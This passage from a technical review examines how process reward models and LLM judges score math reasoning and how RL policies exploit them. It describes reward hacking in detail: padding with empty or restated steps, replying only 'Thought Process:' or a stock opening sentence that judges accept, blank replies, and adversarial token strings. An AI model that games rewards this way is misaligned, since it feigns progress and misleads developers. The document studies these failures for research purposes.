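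The table supports a weaker claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models judge whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the question. Without the question, the Skywork models keep 81% and 93% of the benefit of selection, but the whole benefit was only two or three points. The RLHFlow models keep 71% and 77%, so the question contributes about a quarter of their benefit. Swapping in a wrong question did more harm than removing the question, which shows that the models use the question when they have one.

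A reward model can often judge solutions well without the question, and for legitimate reasons. The long solution to the train problem mentions 14:40 and 17:15, so a reader could reconstruct most of the question from it, and could see the faulty sum either way. Ignoring the question becomes dangerous if a policy can earn a high reward by solving an easier problem than the one it received. Best-of-n selection cannot test for this, because swapping the question makes every candidate equally irrelevant. The developer has to pair a sound solution with the wrong question and check whether its score falls.

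### Rewording traces and corrupting their logic

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) included that check in PRM-BiasBench, a set of traces based on ProcessBench that GPT-4o edited in eight ways. Four kinds of edit change only the wording or the order of phrases within a step, so they should leave the score unchanged. The other four damage the reasoning or its connection to the question. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

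| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder phrases within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap the question for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

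Rewording had almost no effect on average, and most individual scores moved by less than 0.1. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these PRMs have largely overcome the length and style biases of earlier outcome reward models.

Several details weaken this encouraging result. They manually reviewed only the edits that moved the score by more than 0.5 and discarded the faulty ones. Faulty edits that barely moved the score stayed in the data, so the averages may make the PRMs look slightly more stable than they are. The averages also combine correct and incorrect traces, although the dangerous case is an incorrect trace whose score rises. Even a shift of 0.01 can matter, because GRPO can magnify it into a large advantage.

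The models penalized damaged logic unevenly. For false assumptions, Qwen's scores fell by 0.78 on average. Many traces lost their whole score, but a substantial number lost almost nothing. Skywork's model reacted weakly on average. Some of these misses may be reasonable. In a published example, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step about remainders, and the calculation may not depend on that assumption.

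The paper's results for swapped questions are inconsistent. According to the text and plots, Skywork's model reliably penalised the mismatch, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, while Qwen's largely failed to penalise it. But the table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen. Until someone reruns the test, it is unclear which model is better at detecting an irrelevant solution.

Changing the numbers in the question lowered the score that Qwen's process reward model (PRM) gave the solution by 0.85 points on average, even though the solution was as fluent as before. The model must therefore be comparing the solution with the question, so Tiwari and colleagues are overstating the problem, at least for this model, when they call current PRMs "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning.

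A harsher test used an automated search to find token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 added tokens, the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM rose from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions that the search had not used. The average from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the average from Qwen's PRM fell from 0.287 to 0.245. This proves that the smaller Skywork model has a weakness, but the search may have been too limited to find one in the other two. A policy in training is also unlikely to write these sequences, because it starts from ordinary text.

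### Adding and reordering steps

PRM-BiasBench changes the wording inside existing steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab and colleagues changed the structure of the trace. They tested five PRMs on 4,687 traces for 1,000 problems, about half of them with a deliberately inserted error. Each of their three edits leaves the final answer unchanged:

- **Step inflation** inserts restatements such as "To summarise the progress so far", followed by a paraphrase.
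- **Reordering** moves steps that do not depend on one another.
- **Confidence markers** put a phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition" before each step.

The test measures two effects of editing the traces. Score inflation is a rise in a trace's score, and its rate is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10%. Lost correlation is the drop in correlation between score and correctness across the whole set.

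Both the average score and the gap between sound and flawed traces need to be measured, because an edit can change one without changing the other. For example, suppose a sound trace scores 0.8 and a flawed one 0.4. An edit that adds 0.1 to each raises the average but leaves the gap unchanged. If the edit instead lowers the sound trace to 0.7 and raises the flawed one to 0.5, the average stays at 0.6 but the gap halves.

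Inflated scores can affect training even when correlation does not drop. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a gain shared by all eight answers disappears, but the policy does not pad all eight at first. If only one answer contains restatements, only that answer gets the extra 0.1, and training reinforces the padding.

| Model | Correlation before edits | Lost: added steps | Lost: reordering | Lost: confidence markers | Inflated: added steps | Inflated: reordering | Inflated: confidence markers |
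|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

The weaknesses differ from model to model. Added steps hurt the Qwen and DeepSeek models most, while reordering hurt Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's most. Qwen's model had the best correlation with correctness before the edits and the highest rate of inflation after them. RLHFlow's model looks robust, but its correlation was only 0.100 before the edits, so there was little for them to reduce. For most of the models, confidence markers had the smallest effect.

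Restatements lowered the average score from Math-Shepherd's PRM by 0.027 but raised the scores of 22.4% of traces by more than 10%. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that padding does not raise scores. Neutral filler reduced the correlation by only 0.012, so restatements do more harm than extra text in general.

Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering as random noise. If the edit adds noise that is unrelated to both the original score and correctness, the correlation shrinks to

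ρ′ = ρ × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

where σ_S² is the variance of the original scores and σ_η² that of the noise. For Math-Shepherd's PRM, the correlation fell from 0.381 to 0.229. By this formula, that would take noise with about 1.8 times the variance of the scores themselves.

Their plot suggests a different explanation. After reordering, the scores of incorrect traces tended to rise, while those of correct traces stayed roughly the same. This kind of error depends on whether the trace is correct, and it is worse for training than random noise because it favours wrong solutions.

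Some of the reordered traces may have deserved a different score. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited traces and found invalid reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered traces, 3.6% of those with added steps, and 1.1% of those with confidence markers. Shihab and colleagues removed the traces that failed, but the annotators had checked only the sample, so other invalid reorderings probably remain.

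### Why the two tests disagree about Qwen's model

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores hardly changed when Tiwari and colleagues made existing steps wordier in PRM-BiasBench, but 47.6% of its scores rose by more than 10% when Shihab and colleagues inserted new steps in *EST-PRM*. Both results can be true because the tests differ in what they add and in how they combine step scores. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score, while Shihab and colleagues used the mean.

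Adding three restatements to the invented four-step trace used earlier to compare aggregation rules raised the mean step score by 17%, enough to count as inflated here, and left the minimum unchanged. Making the same four steps wordier would change neither the mean nor the minimum if the PRM gave each step the same score as before.

The same restatements raised the sound trace's mean by only 4%. If Qwen's model behaves similarly, padding would mainly inflate the scores of flawed traces, which make up about half of the set. That would be consistent with the 47.6% rate, but the published rates combine correct and incorrect traces. The 47.6% is also only the share of traces that crossed the threshold, and does not measure how far their scores rose. Because the threshold is relative, a score that starts at 0.10 needs to rise by only 0.01, while one that starts at 0.80 needs to rise by 0.08.

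A developer should test the whole scoring procedure, including the rule that training will use to combine step scores. For example, Qwen's model may be safe from padding when a solution's score is its minimum step score, but easy to exploit with padding when the step scores are averaged.

### Looking inside the network

An editing test reveals only the features that the tester thought to change. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM for features that distinguish the traces of reasoning models from ordinary mathematical solutions.

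Dontsov and colleagues began by using a process reward model (PRM) to guide generation. At each step of a solution, a language model wrote five possible continuations, and they kept the one that the PRM scored highest. This helped four standard mathematics models, in some cases raising accuracy by a relative 70% or so. It did not help two of the three reasoning models on any benchmark. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 34% to 29.8% on MinervaMath. The third, a distilled DeepSeek model, rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench. That result appears in the appendix, although the paper summarises the method as consistently failing with reasoning models.

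Researchers tested what a process reward model (PRM) was responding to by using linear regression to predict its score from the activations at each layer. For standard solutions, early-layer activations explained almost none of the variation in scores. For reasoning models' traces, activations explained more than 60% of it from the second layer onward. Early layers have done little processing, so the scores must correlate with fairly simple properties of those traces.

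They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a kind of equation or a pattern of spaces. From 32,768 features in a middle layer, they selected 50 that were consistently more active on reasoning models' traces. Ten responded to mathematical content or the language of mathematical argument. The other 40 responded to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and similar details.

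The 80% applies only to the 50 features that Dontsov and colleagues chose because they distinguish two kinds of text, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between those texts. It does not measure the share of all the PRM's features that track formatting, or the share of its reward that comes from formatting. Any network that reads text needs to represent spaces and punctuation, so the presence of these features does not show that they affect the reward. Showing that would require switching them off and scoring the traces again, which the study did not do.

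A process reward model that helps choose steps for one kind of model may not help with another, so test traces should come from the policy the developer intends to train.

### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks save a developer from building such tests, but most of them measure accuracy on fixed examples and do not isolate surface features.

ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step. It can probably no longer separate today's strongest judges well, since o1-mini had already reached an F1 of 87.9 by January 2025. PRMBench covers more kinds of error. According to *Sailing by the Stars*, a language model altered the steps and people checked the results, which are labelled with specific faults grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity.

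A benchmark can itself reward a surface feature. In the original RewardBench, a model could do well on the mathematics pairs by preferring short text. Each pair sets a human-written reference solution against a wrong one from a fine-tuned GPT-4 (*RewardBench*, 2024). *AceMath* (2024) notes that the references are typically shorter and less detailed than machine-written solutions, which may partly explain why accuracy exceeded 95%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) raises the same concern, that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps.

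In a replacement called RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, which is then compared with nine wrong ones. Most reward models picked the correct solution about 30% of the time or less. Part of that drop comes from the larger number of candidates. A model that picks the correct solution in 95% of pairs would rank it above all nine wrong ones 63% of the time, if its errors were independent. The rest of the drop suggests that the original pairs were easier, either because of their style or because their errors were more obvious.

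*RM-R1* (2025) describes RM-Bench as a test of sensitivity to subtle differences in content and resistance to stylistic bias. Each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with added formatting. Within each style, correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems have almost the same length. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports averages of 319 and 321 tokens for the concise versions, and 720 for both correct and incorrect answers in the formatted versions. In the Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones the incorrect answer does. A model that always chose the longer answer would therefore score close to 100% on Easy mathematics and close to zero on Hard.

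The Easy and Hard scores are more informative than their average. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrained a reward model with less weight on training pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. Accuracy fell by 41 points on Easy, to 46.3%, and rose by 30 points on Hard, to 72.0%. The average fell by only about five points, even though the model's bias had reversed.

RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones in areas such as reasoning, chat and safety. The five models that Fein and colleagues studied averaged 70.1%. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the public leaderboard at the time. About five points separated first and fifth place on that leaderboard.

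The benchmark's top model was still sensitive to wording. Fein and colleagues gave it multiple-choice versions of grade-school problems and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer. The model ranked the hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. Confidence markers had a much smaller effect in *EST-PRM*, but those tests added assertive phrases to PRM inputs rather than doubt to short answers.

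### From test scores to training results

Few studies have run frozen tests and training on the same reward model, so there is little evidence on how well the tests predict what happens in training. The existing evidence gives little reason to trust a reward model because it passed frozen tests. Rewording barely changed the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which also withstood the token search, yet when Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy against it, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell to zero. Some of the judges Lyu and colleagues tested likewise did well on ordinary answers but accepted empty ones.

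Training samples far more answers than a test does, which helps explain such results. Suppose a policy writes a certain kind of worthless answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model always accepts it. A test on 4,687 randomly drawn answers, the size of the *EST-PRM* set, would miss it 95% of the time. Training on the scale of R1-Zero, with about 5.3 million sampled answers, would produce it about 53 times at that initial rate, and the rate would rise because each acceptance reinforces it.

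A failed test is more useful than a passed one because it identifies at least one change that training could reinforce. If restatements raise the score of flawed traces, for example, the developer can alter the aggregation rule or the training data before training starts. Whether training will reinforce restatements depends on how often the policy already produces something similar, so Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial run of reinforcement learning before deployment, in addition to tests on fixed text.

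## What policies learn from process reward models

Testing a PRM on fixed text shows what it could reward, but it takes a training run to see which of those rewards a policy finds. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on mathematics problems using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that needs a second network to estimate the baseline. The policy's reward was the sum of the PRM's scores for every step, plus 5 points if the final answer was right. The PRM had learned from hard labels of the kind used in Math-Shepherd.

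Training with the answer check alone raised accuracy on the MATH test set from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and later passes made it worse. Solutions grew much longer, with many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained policy wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula" and "Solve" as separate steps, without doing any of these things. The PRM scored each step between 0.93 and 0.98. The policy then added steps of a single word or an emoji, and its total reached 146 points, compared with 5 for a right answer.

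This run had two faults. The PRM wrongly gave high scores to empty headings, and the reward summed the step scores, so later filler raised the total even though each piece scored only 0.12 to 0.20. Once Gao and colleagues limited the step scores so that extra steps no longer raised the total, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above the answer check alone. Adding an outcome reward model to the check barely changed accuracy (30.57% against 30.58%), probably because the model only estimates whether the answer is correct, which the check already establishes.

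### Two PRMs and two kinds of failure

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The reward used only PRM scores, with no answer check, and they measured accuracy separately. One run used the last step's score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. The other used the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

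Under the Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, about one of the exam's 30 problems. The solutions were elaborate but flawed. Under the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every question with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

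The Qwen PRM judged that sentence correctly, since it learned to find wrong steps and the sentence contains none. The minimum over a single harmless step is close to 1, and the reward did not require an answer to the question. The medical experiments described earlier also used the minimum, but they gave zero reward to a trace without a readable final answer, and accuracy improved. Some other empty replies are rewarded because of scoring errors, such as the "Happy Birthday." that one of Cheng and colleagues' policies learned to write.

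The Skywork run is more informative about surface features because the policy did write solutions. The PRM estimates the probability that a solution will succeed. By the end of training, its estimate was above 0.8 for a policy that was wrong at least 96% of the time.

The flat accuracy is weak evidence that the PRM stopped the policy from learning, because the problems may have been too hard. If a policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so even a perfect answer check would rarely have a correct answer to reinforce. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve only when the training problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training,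 and not when they were far too hard. Tiwari and colleagues did not run a comparison with the answer check as the reward.

The rise in reward does not depend on whether the policy could have learned. Nearly every solution was wrong at both the start and the end of the run, so an accurate estimate of success would have stayed low throughout.

### How much of the gain came from wording

To test what the policy had learned from the Skywork PRM, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 exam problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The policy had not trained on these problems. If the higher scores reflected better reasoning, they should persist after the rewording.

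| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the mean by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

One objection is that rewording may lower any solution's score. The paper does not report scores for reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would have shown whether it does. In PRM-BiasBench, rephrasing ordinary traces lowered the scores from Skywork's PRM by only 0.02 on average. Subtracting 0.02 from the drop would reduce the style share from 43% to 38%, and subtracting 0.05 would reduce it to 30%. For this effect to explain the whole drop, it would have to be about eight times as large as it was on ordinary traces.

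However, the PRM-BiasBench figure comes from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, while the policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which was much easier to fool in the token search. Training also selects for high-scoring text, and some of that text will score well because of quirks of the PRM that almost any edit would disturb. Such text need not have a style that a reader would recognise. The policy would still have gained reward from wording rather than reasoning, so this affects how the 43% should be described more than how large it is.

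The 57% assigned to content is harder to defend. What the policy learned produced almost no right answers on the training problems. Rewording a solution changes its sentences but keeps the number of steps, their order and any closing check, which can also be surface features. Rewording also replaces one style with another, so if the PRM gives high scores to the fluent prose of the model that did the rewording, the reworded solutions score too well and the 43% is too low. Some of the 0.226 may come from reasoning that improved without reaching the answer, but the test cannot distinguish this from a more impressive structure.

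The estimate also covers only one PRM. The policy trained against the Qwen PRM left nothing to analyse except its opening sentence.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A developer with an answer key could avoid these failures by dropping the PRM. The main reason not to is that an answer check also rewards solutions that are right by luck or recall. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on final answers. Four annotators sorted 131 faults in its solutions with right answers into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* when *x* might be zero. In another type, errors happen to produce the right answer, as when a solution cancels the sixes in 16/64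 to get 1/4.

A Miracle Step is a jump to the correct result that does not follow from the preceding work. In one example, the problem was to find all pairs of functions satisfying an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then produced the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for *n* = 1 and gave it as the only solution.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to such answers. They made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. Across four benchmarks, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The correct answer appeared for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other faults. This fits memorisation from pre-training, though the model may also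 have estimated some answers from cues in the question. Mang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which found similar shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that rewarding only the final answer encourages models to guess and then verify, because that always earns more reward than giving up. No controlled training experiment has tested this yet, but one result points against it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude check the reasoning behind correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it was flawed in 26% of them. After training that rewarded only the final answer, 8% were flawed. The two figures may not come from the same problems, but they provide no evidence that answer-only training made the reasoning less sound.

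### The Rubric Reward Model

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a model that grades the whole solution against a rubric specific to the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics to catch the faults the team had catalogued. A rubric might require a solution to justify a general claim rather than test a few cases. Gemini then graded sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the grades. This Rubric Reward Model detected unsound solutions with right answers better than an existing PRM did, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.38.

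The same base model was trained for 200 steps with each reward. The table gives results on AIME 2024, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds. In the second column, Gemini also had to accept the reasoning.

| Training reward | Right answer | Right answer and accepted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Over the whole evaluation, solutions with Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and those with unchecked preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute that increase to more detailed working, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

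The figures for 1,024 attempts are sensitive to Gemini's grading errors. If Gemini wrongly accepts 1% of unsound solutions and a model produces 100 of them for one problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The drop in Miracle Steps does not have this weakness. But Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training grades and judged the results, so the trained model may have learned to produce what Gemini accepts. That is less likely to explain a drop of this size, because human annotators agreed well with Gemini's verdicts and found no bias toward the rubric-trained model.

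Rubric training also made solutions longer. Mang and colleagues argue that this was not reward hacking, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.24). But a policy that pads its work to raise its score would also produce long solutions that are less often correct, so this correlation does not rule out reward hacking. The relevant figure is the correlation between length and rubric score among equally sound solutions, which they did not report. The reward model also gave its top score of 10 to some unsound solutions. They made up 17.6% of the right-answer solutions with that score, and a longer run would have given the policy more time to learn to produce them.

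### A PRM that held up better

Trained PRMs have sometimes outperformed the answer check as well. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs on the solutions in PRM800K. The first learned from the human labels. For the second, they discarded the labels and used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which judged about 13 solutions together and rated how plausible each step was as the location of the first error. The second PRM learned to pick the locations with the highest ratings.

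They then trained three policies with the minimum-based method of Cheng and colleagues. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, over three runs each. An asterisk marks results from the last saved version before the policy collapsed in at least one run.

| Policy | Answer check only | PRM from human labels only | PRM without labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to test | 48.6%* |
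| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |

The PRM without labels beat the answer check on all three policies, and the two mathematics models finished all 532 updates without collapsing. This is an exception to the expectation that training on a PRM alone must end in reward hacking, although a longer run might still have failed.

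The PRM trained on human labels gave a score of about 0.65 to a reply containing only blank lines, and the policies learned to exploit this. On the general Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs failed, the one trained on human labels at around step 30 and the other at around step 100. The second failure was milder. Asked to find a coefficient of a parabola through two points, the policy wrote that it would start by using the two points, then stopped. The step was correct and scored 0.98. This resembles the collapse under Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which also gave a high score to a correct beginning with no solution after it.

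Gadetsky and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the labels or the training method. They trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised training, but on labels from the second PRM. The policy stopped giving blank replies and instead packed its whole solution into one long step, which was correct in the published example. The labels therefore determined what kind of hacking appeared, though the experiment does not show what in the human labels led to high scores for blank text.

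Accuracy at finding errors does not explain the result. The PRM without labels averaged an F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which a policy exploited within 100 steps, averaged 73.5. The comparison is rough because the two PRMs were used to train different policies on different problems, but it is another reason not to choose a training reward by benchmark score.

### The same PRMs as filters

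Tiwari and colleagues found that two PRMs failed as sole rewards. Ye and colleagues got useful results from the same two PRMs by combining each with an answer check. They compared two ways of doing this. Blending adds the PRM's average step score to the reward. Filtering uses the PRM only to select answers. The policy writes more answers than the update needs, the PRM ranks the correct ones by average step score, and the lowest-ranked ones are discarded. The answer check alone sets the reward for the remaining answers.

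The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The last column shows the better of two versions of the filter, which differ in how they choose among wrong answers.

| Policy | Answer check only | Blended | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

On every policy, blending did worse than using no PRM. Solutions grew steadily longer and filled with repetitive steps, as expected when padding raises the average. Filtering helped modestly, and with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM it still reached 51.0% on the larger Qwen policy. On Llama, however, the other version of the filter scored 22.7%, below the answer check alone.

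The filter was also only moderately selective. When it discarded the lower-ranked half of the correct answers, it removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the policy trained with the filter, and in 8% of those from the policy trained with the answer check alone.

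*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used the process score only among correct answers, but kept it as a reward. Instead of a trained PRM, it used a 20-billion-parameter model prompted to grade the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1, given a reference solution. When these grades were the only reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% by step 300. The solutions then became very long, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum.

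One method computes two advantages and adds them. The first compares all the answers by correctness, and the second compares only the correct answers by their grades, so a wrong answer can never gain from its grade. The second advantage also gives the policy something to learn from when every answer in a group is right. With the correctness check alone, the share of groups that were all right or all wrong rose from about 40% to 69% during training. Accuracy peaked at 51.3% with both advantages and at 46.3% with the correctness check alone. However, padding in correct solutions can still earn a higher grade.

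### What separated the successes from the failures

An answer check in the reward does not protect a policy by itself. The 2024 run by Gao and colleagues and the blended runs all included one. When Gadetsky and colleagues added checked answers on a tenth of the problems, final accuracy did not reliably improve, and in one case the collapse came earlier. The balance between the two rewards matters more. In the run by Gao and colleagues, a policy could collect 146 points from the PRM but only 5 for a correct answer, whereas a filter cannot make a wrong answer count as right.

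The balance between task and process rewards may also need to change during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with a task reward and a process reward of fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the task reward fell. One suggested explanation is that the agent overused desirable habits, such as inspecting its work, until it had too few interactions left to finish the task.

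The policy's ability probably also matters. In the successful runs, the policies could already solve many of their training problems, so the PRM had sound solutions to rank above the unsound ones. Tiwari and colleagues' policy produced almost no sound solutions, and the easiest way to raise its score was to make wrong solutions look better. The results for the PRM without labels partly support this explanation, since it failed with the general Qwen2.5-7B but not with the mathematics model of the same size. But those two policies differ in more than ability, and nobody has trained one policy against one PRM on both easy and hard problems.

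In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs have a clearer advantage in choosing among finished answers than in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better. The filtering results fit that conclusion because a filter uses the PRM to choose among answers, though it does so during training.

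## What policies learn from LLM judges

Unlike a PRM, an LLM judge needs no step labels. Some pipelines give the judge a reference answer, and it only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches. Others give it no reference, so it must work out whether the solution is right. Policies have exploited both setups by getting judges with a reference answer to accept replies that contain no solution, and judges without one to accept fluent solutions that are wrong.

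### Replies with no solution in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that collapsed. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its replies by comparing them with reference answers. During training the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's replies were just the words "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were a sentence such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

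One policy trained against a PRM had converged on almost the same sentence, but that PRM correctly assessed the sentence as containing no mistake. Here the judge had a reference answer, and the reply contained nothing that could match it.

To find out how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten empty replies to a range of judges, on questions from five reasoning datasets. Four of the replies were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were openers such as "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The general-purpose models had instructions to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The last column of the table gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of how well judges compare ordinary answers with reference answers.

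| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers barely predicts its results in the first two columns. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are equally accurate, but one accepts empty replies more than four times as often as the other.

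Larger judges are not necessarily harder to fool either. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had a low acceptance rate and good accuracy, but the acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the question itself and compares its own answer with the reference, ignoring the policy's reply. In support of this, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for empty replies on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero when the question was removed from the prompt. With the question included, it also accepted fewer empty replies on competition problems (54.0%), which it would often fail to solve. However, Llama-3-70B accepted more empty replies on competition problems than on grade-school ones, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

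Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts gave erratic results. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on a set of questions from many subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school problems. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on the same grade-school problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Some newer models still have this weakness. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost no empty replies, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of questions, even though the prompt left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense.

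### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Developers accept this risk because rule-based checks reject many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based programs that compare answers with a key. Nearly every answer they accepted was correct. But on a strong reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems, the simplest program rejected 14% of the correct ones, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. A typical error was rejecting 45° when the key had π/4. On general science questions, even the best of the three rejected 42% of correct answers.

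They therefore had a judge reread only the answers that the rule had rejected. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with the combined reward on three sets of questions. The table shows results for the best saved version from each run. The first two columns give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Reward | DeepScaleR training set | Skywork-OR1 training set | Science training set |
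|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rule and untuned 1.5B judge | 57.3% | not run | not run |
| Rule and General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rule and fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

General-Verifier is a published judge that other researchers had trained for this purpose. The two 1.5-billion-parameter judges are the same model before and after fine-tuning on about 20,000 gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among the answers that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct ones the judge recognised from 49% to 62%, and made the answers it accepted more likely to be correct.

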